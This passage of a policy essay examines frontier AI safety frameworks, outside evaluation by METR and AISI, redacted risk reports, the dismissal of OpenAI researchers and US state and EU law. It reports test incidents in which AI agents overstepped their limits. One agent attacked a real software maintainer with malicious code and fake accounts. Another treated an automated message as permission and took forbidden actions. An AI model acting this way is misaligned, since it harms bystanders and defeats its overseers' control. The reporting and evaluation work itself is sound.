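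But a company's candour provides assurance only if someone outside the company can act on it. Anthropic included a review by Claude, but Claude can hardly be an independent reviewer of an argument about its own trustworthiness. METR also reviewed the misalignment argument, but its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the report itself, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication.

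The timing also differs from that of a safety case. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, not before each release, and much of each report therefore concerns models already in use. It must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The internal model may therefore have been in use inside the company for weeks before anyone outside can read about the risks.

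Anthropic doesn't claim that its present arrangement is enough. It comes close to the critics' position when it writes in its policy that the best approach is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines call for safety documentation before a training run continues, when it can still change the decision. The guidelines are weaker on what the documentation must show, because a full safety case is only an "aspirational north star" and falling short of one breaks no rule. OpenAI can therefore continue a run on weaker evidence than would be accepted in aviation or nuclear power, and it decides how much weaker that evidence can be.

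Google DeepMind has written safety cases into its procedure more directly. Under the third version of its framework, from September 2025, it reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached one of its capability thresholds, and it extended this practice to large-scale internal use of models that reach its thresholds for AI research. The safety case has to show that the company has reduced the risks to a manageable level, and the company decides what is manageable. Khlaaf and West's objection to an earlier version therefore still applies, because they wanted the target to come from a limit that society had set.

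The company has also developed at least one such argument, that a model lacked the abilities needed to scheme, in enough detail for outside reviewers to identify unsupported claims. The format worked as intended there, but this was an inability argument, which will no longer hold as models improve.

### How the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) is the most detailed comparison of the frameworks as written. The researchers graded twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses, evaluates and reduces risks, and who is responsible for each of these tasks. Anthropic scored highest with 35% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%.

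The researchers remark that low scores may be natural in a young field. That is a reasonable excuse where the science is missing, as with reliable estimates of the risk of scheming, but a poor one for failing to state how much risk a company will accept, which is mainly a matter for the company to decide. The researchers also calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would score only about half marks, still well above any company's actual score. Much of the shortfall therefore came from companies not adopting what a competitor had already written down.

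The study's four groups of criteria follow the same scheme as the procedure that Campos and colleagues proposed, so a score measures how closely a framework resembles one well-founded view of risk management. A score of 35% doesn't mean that a company is 35% of the way to being safe. The study also grades only what companies wrote, so a grader who read Anthropic's promise to filter requests about biological weapons could not have known that the filters were off for its contractors.

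Anthropic scored highest, but its scores are now out of date because it has since rewritten its policy. The new version would probably gain marks for reporting and outside review and lose marks for giving up the commitment to pause. It is also unclear which document to grade, because Anthropic now handles its statutory obligations in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. A regulator might therefore no longer use the better-known policy to hold the company to account.

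## Has outside testing supplied an independent check?

People who call the frameworks scaffolding also expected outsiders to test what developers claim. In established assurance, an independent assessor can examine the operator's evidence, including evidence the operator would rather not share, and can withhold approval if the evidence is too weak. Even an assessor hired by the manufacturer has some of this power. A certification company working to IEC 61508 can't make a manufacturer let it into a factory, but a manufacturer that keeps it out gets no certificate, and customers may then refuse to buy.

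The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported in May 2026 that governments had largely not created review systems for AI like those for drugs and cars. Much of the outside testing of frontier models, including the work of METR and AISI, depends instead on what developers agree to.

### What METR could see at Anthropic

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with automated research. It agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but it didn't think Anthropic had shown this. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it. METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release,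 including METR's own tests.

METR expected Anthropic to correct the public report, so the review did some good. But customers had been using Opus 4.6 for about three months by then. An assessor whose approval Anthropic needed could have sent the report back before the release.

Anthropic gave METR much better access in the autumn. A METR team has "employee-like access", according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic argues that some of its evidence would help criminals or competitors if it became public, but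 that evaluators can study it in private and publish their conclusions.

METR published its most ambitious review on 5 November. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR had access from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic supplied test scores for unreleased models and internal figures on training, and let METR question its researchers, but it could turn down individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves, so it checked the company's records instead of running its own tests. Records are the right place to look for how fast a company's research is going, but METR had to trust that they were complete.

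### The disagreement over the early-warning threshold

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold by that date. The threshold is a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to AI automating the research.

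Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2 in the public version of its August risk report. According to Brinsa, its central estimate in the private version was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Someone with only the public report couldn't tell whether the figure was closer to 1.2 or 1.97.

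METR did not accuse Anthropic of concealing that it had crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic hadn't crossed it in July.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic has doubled its pace on well-specified tasks compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team. Their main calculation from benchmark scores gave 1.9. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

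Nobody can measure the pace precisely enough to tell whether it is above or below 2. A threshold like this works as an alarm only if the company has agreed beforehand what to do when the answer is unclear.

Readers also can't check METR's work, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged this drawback but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to speed up. METR said where the gaps mattered to its conclusions, and that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

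How much a company removes seems to depend on the subject. Anthropic removed nothing from the lighter review of misalignment that Jurkovic and colleagues published in October, although it had the right to. Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside their companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, nothing important to its conclusions was left out. The pace of research is a more valuable secret, and it may also be what outsiders most need to examine.

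Other industries keep safety evidence secret too. Nuclear regulators don't publish how a plant would fight off an armed attack. The public has some reason to accept this, because the regulator reads the secret plan and can close the plant if the plan is inadequate, whereas METR can only publish its opinion. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full report.

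### What followed from METR's review

Anthropic was selling shares to the public that autumn and had to describe its risks to investors. On 2 November, three days before METR published, it said in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold. A day earlier it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet it, though it was uncertain. Zinner reports that Anthropic based the 10 November statement on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models.

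The order of events makes it hard to credit METR with the change. Anthropic had the same data, had been reading METR's questions for months, and had warned investors before the review came out. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, had also concluded by then that Anthropic had passed the threshold. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and saw only the published version.

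Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications" and would publish more. Under its policy for this stage, it intends to record all critical development work, have AI search the records for suspicious behaviour by staff or models, pursue ambitious security research, and run tougher internal tests of its safeguards. None of these plans requires it to stop, and it promises to delay development only if no competitor is close. When Anthropic did delay training on 30 November, Amodei said the main purpose was security and alignment.

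METR's finding therefore had no formal consequence. A regulator with the same doubts could have made Anthropic resolve them before it went on.

### Could METR act as a bank supervisor does?

Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives them. METR itself has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts AI company staff. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

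The objection about authority is the stronger one. A bank can't ask its supervisor to leave, and the supervisor's agency can order the bank to stop an activity. The October terms improved METR's access but gave it no comparable authority. The social ties are a reasonable worry, but METR has twice this year said publicly that Anthropic's written case was weaker or less clear than it should have been. An evaluator that only wanted to please its host would have had little reason to do so.

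Evaluators still lack settled methods, and more staff and greater independence would not provide them. Cotra warned in September that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature without such methods.

### AISI's access to models

AISI belongs to the British government, so no AI company can dissolve it or replace its staff. But it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI relies on the companies' goodwill, and that changing this would take legislation.

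In September 2026, goodwill was not enough to secure AISI's access to new models. The White House asked the leading companies to withhold them from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI got its access back after 17 days, but a tester may have only a few weeks with a model before its release.

### The July 2026 test

AISI has found behaviour that developers needed to know about, and in July 2026 it did so by accident. Its staff were testing how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks, and had given them internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents used that access against real people who had nothing to do with the test. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it (AISI, 2026). AISI says nobody suffered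 real-world harm.

The incident gave outsiders direct evidence of how a frontier model behaves when the victim is real. It also exposed a weakness in AISI's testing, which had let agents reach the public, whereas a laboratory that crash-tests cars keeps the public away from the track. No rule required Anthropic to review the transcripts before it published its August risk report.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. It then tightened its controls on internet access, began to monitor tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designs tests and their environments, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped. By 1 October AISI was able to resume most of its testing.

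*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), by another team at AISI, used other language models to simulate the internet, so the agent could not reach any real system. The researchers switched off the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and gave it difficult security challenges. It attempted complete attacks on outside software projects more often than two earlier OpenAI models. It often asked for permission first, then treated an automated message as approval. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it still took forbidden actions, though less often.

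Testing in a simulation is safer than testing on the open internet, but the results are less certain. Souly and colleagues think the model's awareness that it was in a simulation may have caused some of the behaviour, but they were still concerned. An outside tester who wants realism has to accept more risk to bystanders or spend heavily on containment.

AISI published these results on 28 September. It could warn OpenAI and the public, but it could not require OpenAI to change or withhold the model.

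### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

An outside evaluator also depends on what a company's employees are free to say. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face in July, and METR published a detailed report in late August. By 2 October, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) had reported that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It cited reports that some of the allegedly shared information might have gone to an outside safety organisation.

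OpenAI gave its account in a statement on 9 October, which Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. It said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called this a breach of trust. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI did not say what the information was.

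The three dismissed researchers dispute OpenAI's account. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. In a joint letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material for his work with other companies. They also feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety, and urged the company to keep its promise to let outside monitors in. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

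Outsiders can't tell which account is right from what the two sides have published. Both could be partly true, since someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share a document that he shouldn't. A company is entitled to protect its secrets, but OpenAI also decides what employees may share, and an employee who misjudges this can lose their job. Other employees may now tell METR less, even if OpenAI was right about these three.

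Aviation accident investigators don't rely on an employer's permission in this way, because they can compel evidence by law. California's new law does protect some AI company employees who report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague responsible for dealing with the problem. It doesn't cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR.

### What the law adds

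That protection comes from SB 53, one of three American state laws on frontier developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) summarises all three, and the law firm Morrison Foerster explains the audits in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The European Union has gone further. The Next Web reported in August that the European Commission can now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine their developers.

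| Law | What it requires or allows | Can an outsider block a release? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Published frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Published frameworks, reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Similar duties, and from 2028 an independent audit every year | No, because the audit is not a condition of release |
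| The EU's AI Act, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Evaluation of models by the Commission, and fines | Yes, though a developer doesn't need approval before it releases a model |

The state laws mostly give officials information, and their penalties are small. New York's law covers developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, and the largest fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of such a developer's revenue. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

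The Illinois audits could come closest to the work of a hired assessor in other industries, depending largely on what the auditors examine. If they only check whether a developer followed its own framework, they could approve a company that followed a weak one. And a developer that releases a new model every few months will release several between audits.

Only the European law gives an outsider something like the power to refuse. Unlike in aviation, though, the developer can release a model first, and the Commission then has to find grounds for acting. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it may not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research, the kind of use METR was examining at Anthropic.

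### The case for "trust but verify"

The most developed defence of the state laws is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Scott Singer was the lead writer, with Ziosi and eleven others. They argue that legislators may lock in bad rules if they act too early, but that serious harm may come first if they wait for proof. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence legislators lack. The law lets companies design their own precautions, because companies have most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those precautions. Public bodies then check the companies' claims.

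Ziosi and her co-writers call the law a first step. They want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also expect many governments to want confidence in a model's safety testing before allowing it to be deployed. One of the writers has since joined Anthropic and an adviser has joined OpenAI, though this doesn't make the argument wrong.

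Company policies change so often that a law fixing the details of one would soon be out of date. That is a reason to let companies choose their methods, but a regulator can do that and still keep the power to refuse approval, as Britain's offshore regulator does with safety cases. So uncertainty about the right rules doesn't by itself explain why nobody should have that power.

Most outsiders currently cannot fully verify developers' safety claims. METR verified some of Anthropic's claims in private, and the public had to take METR's word for much of the result. A public body with legal access to the same evidence could do better, even if it had to keep the evidence secret, because it could act on what it read.

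In June the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two frontier models, which showed that an outsider can stop a model. The federal government has done much less to show what standard it applies. Under the voluntary federal framework, officials assess models' hacking abilities against a classified benchmark. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. The paper proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already hold security clearances and take no money from the developers they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.
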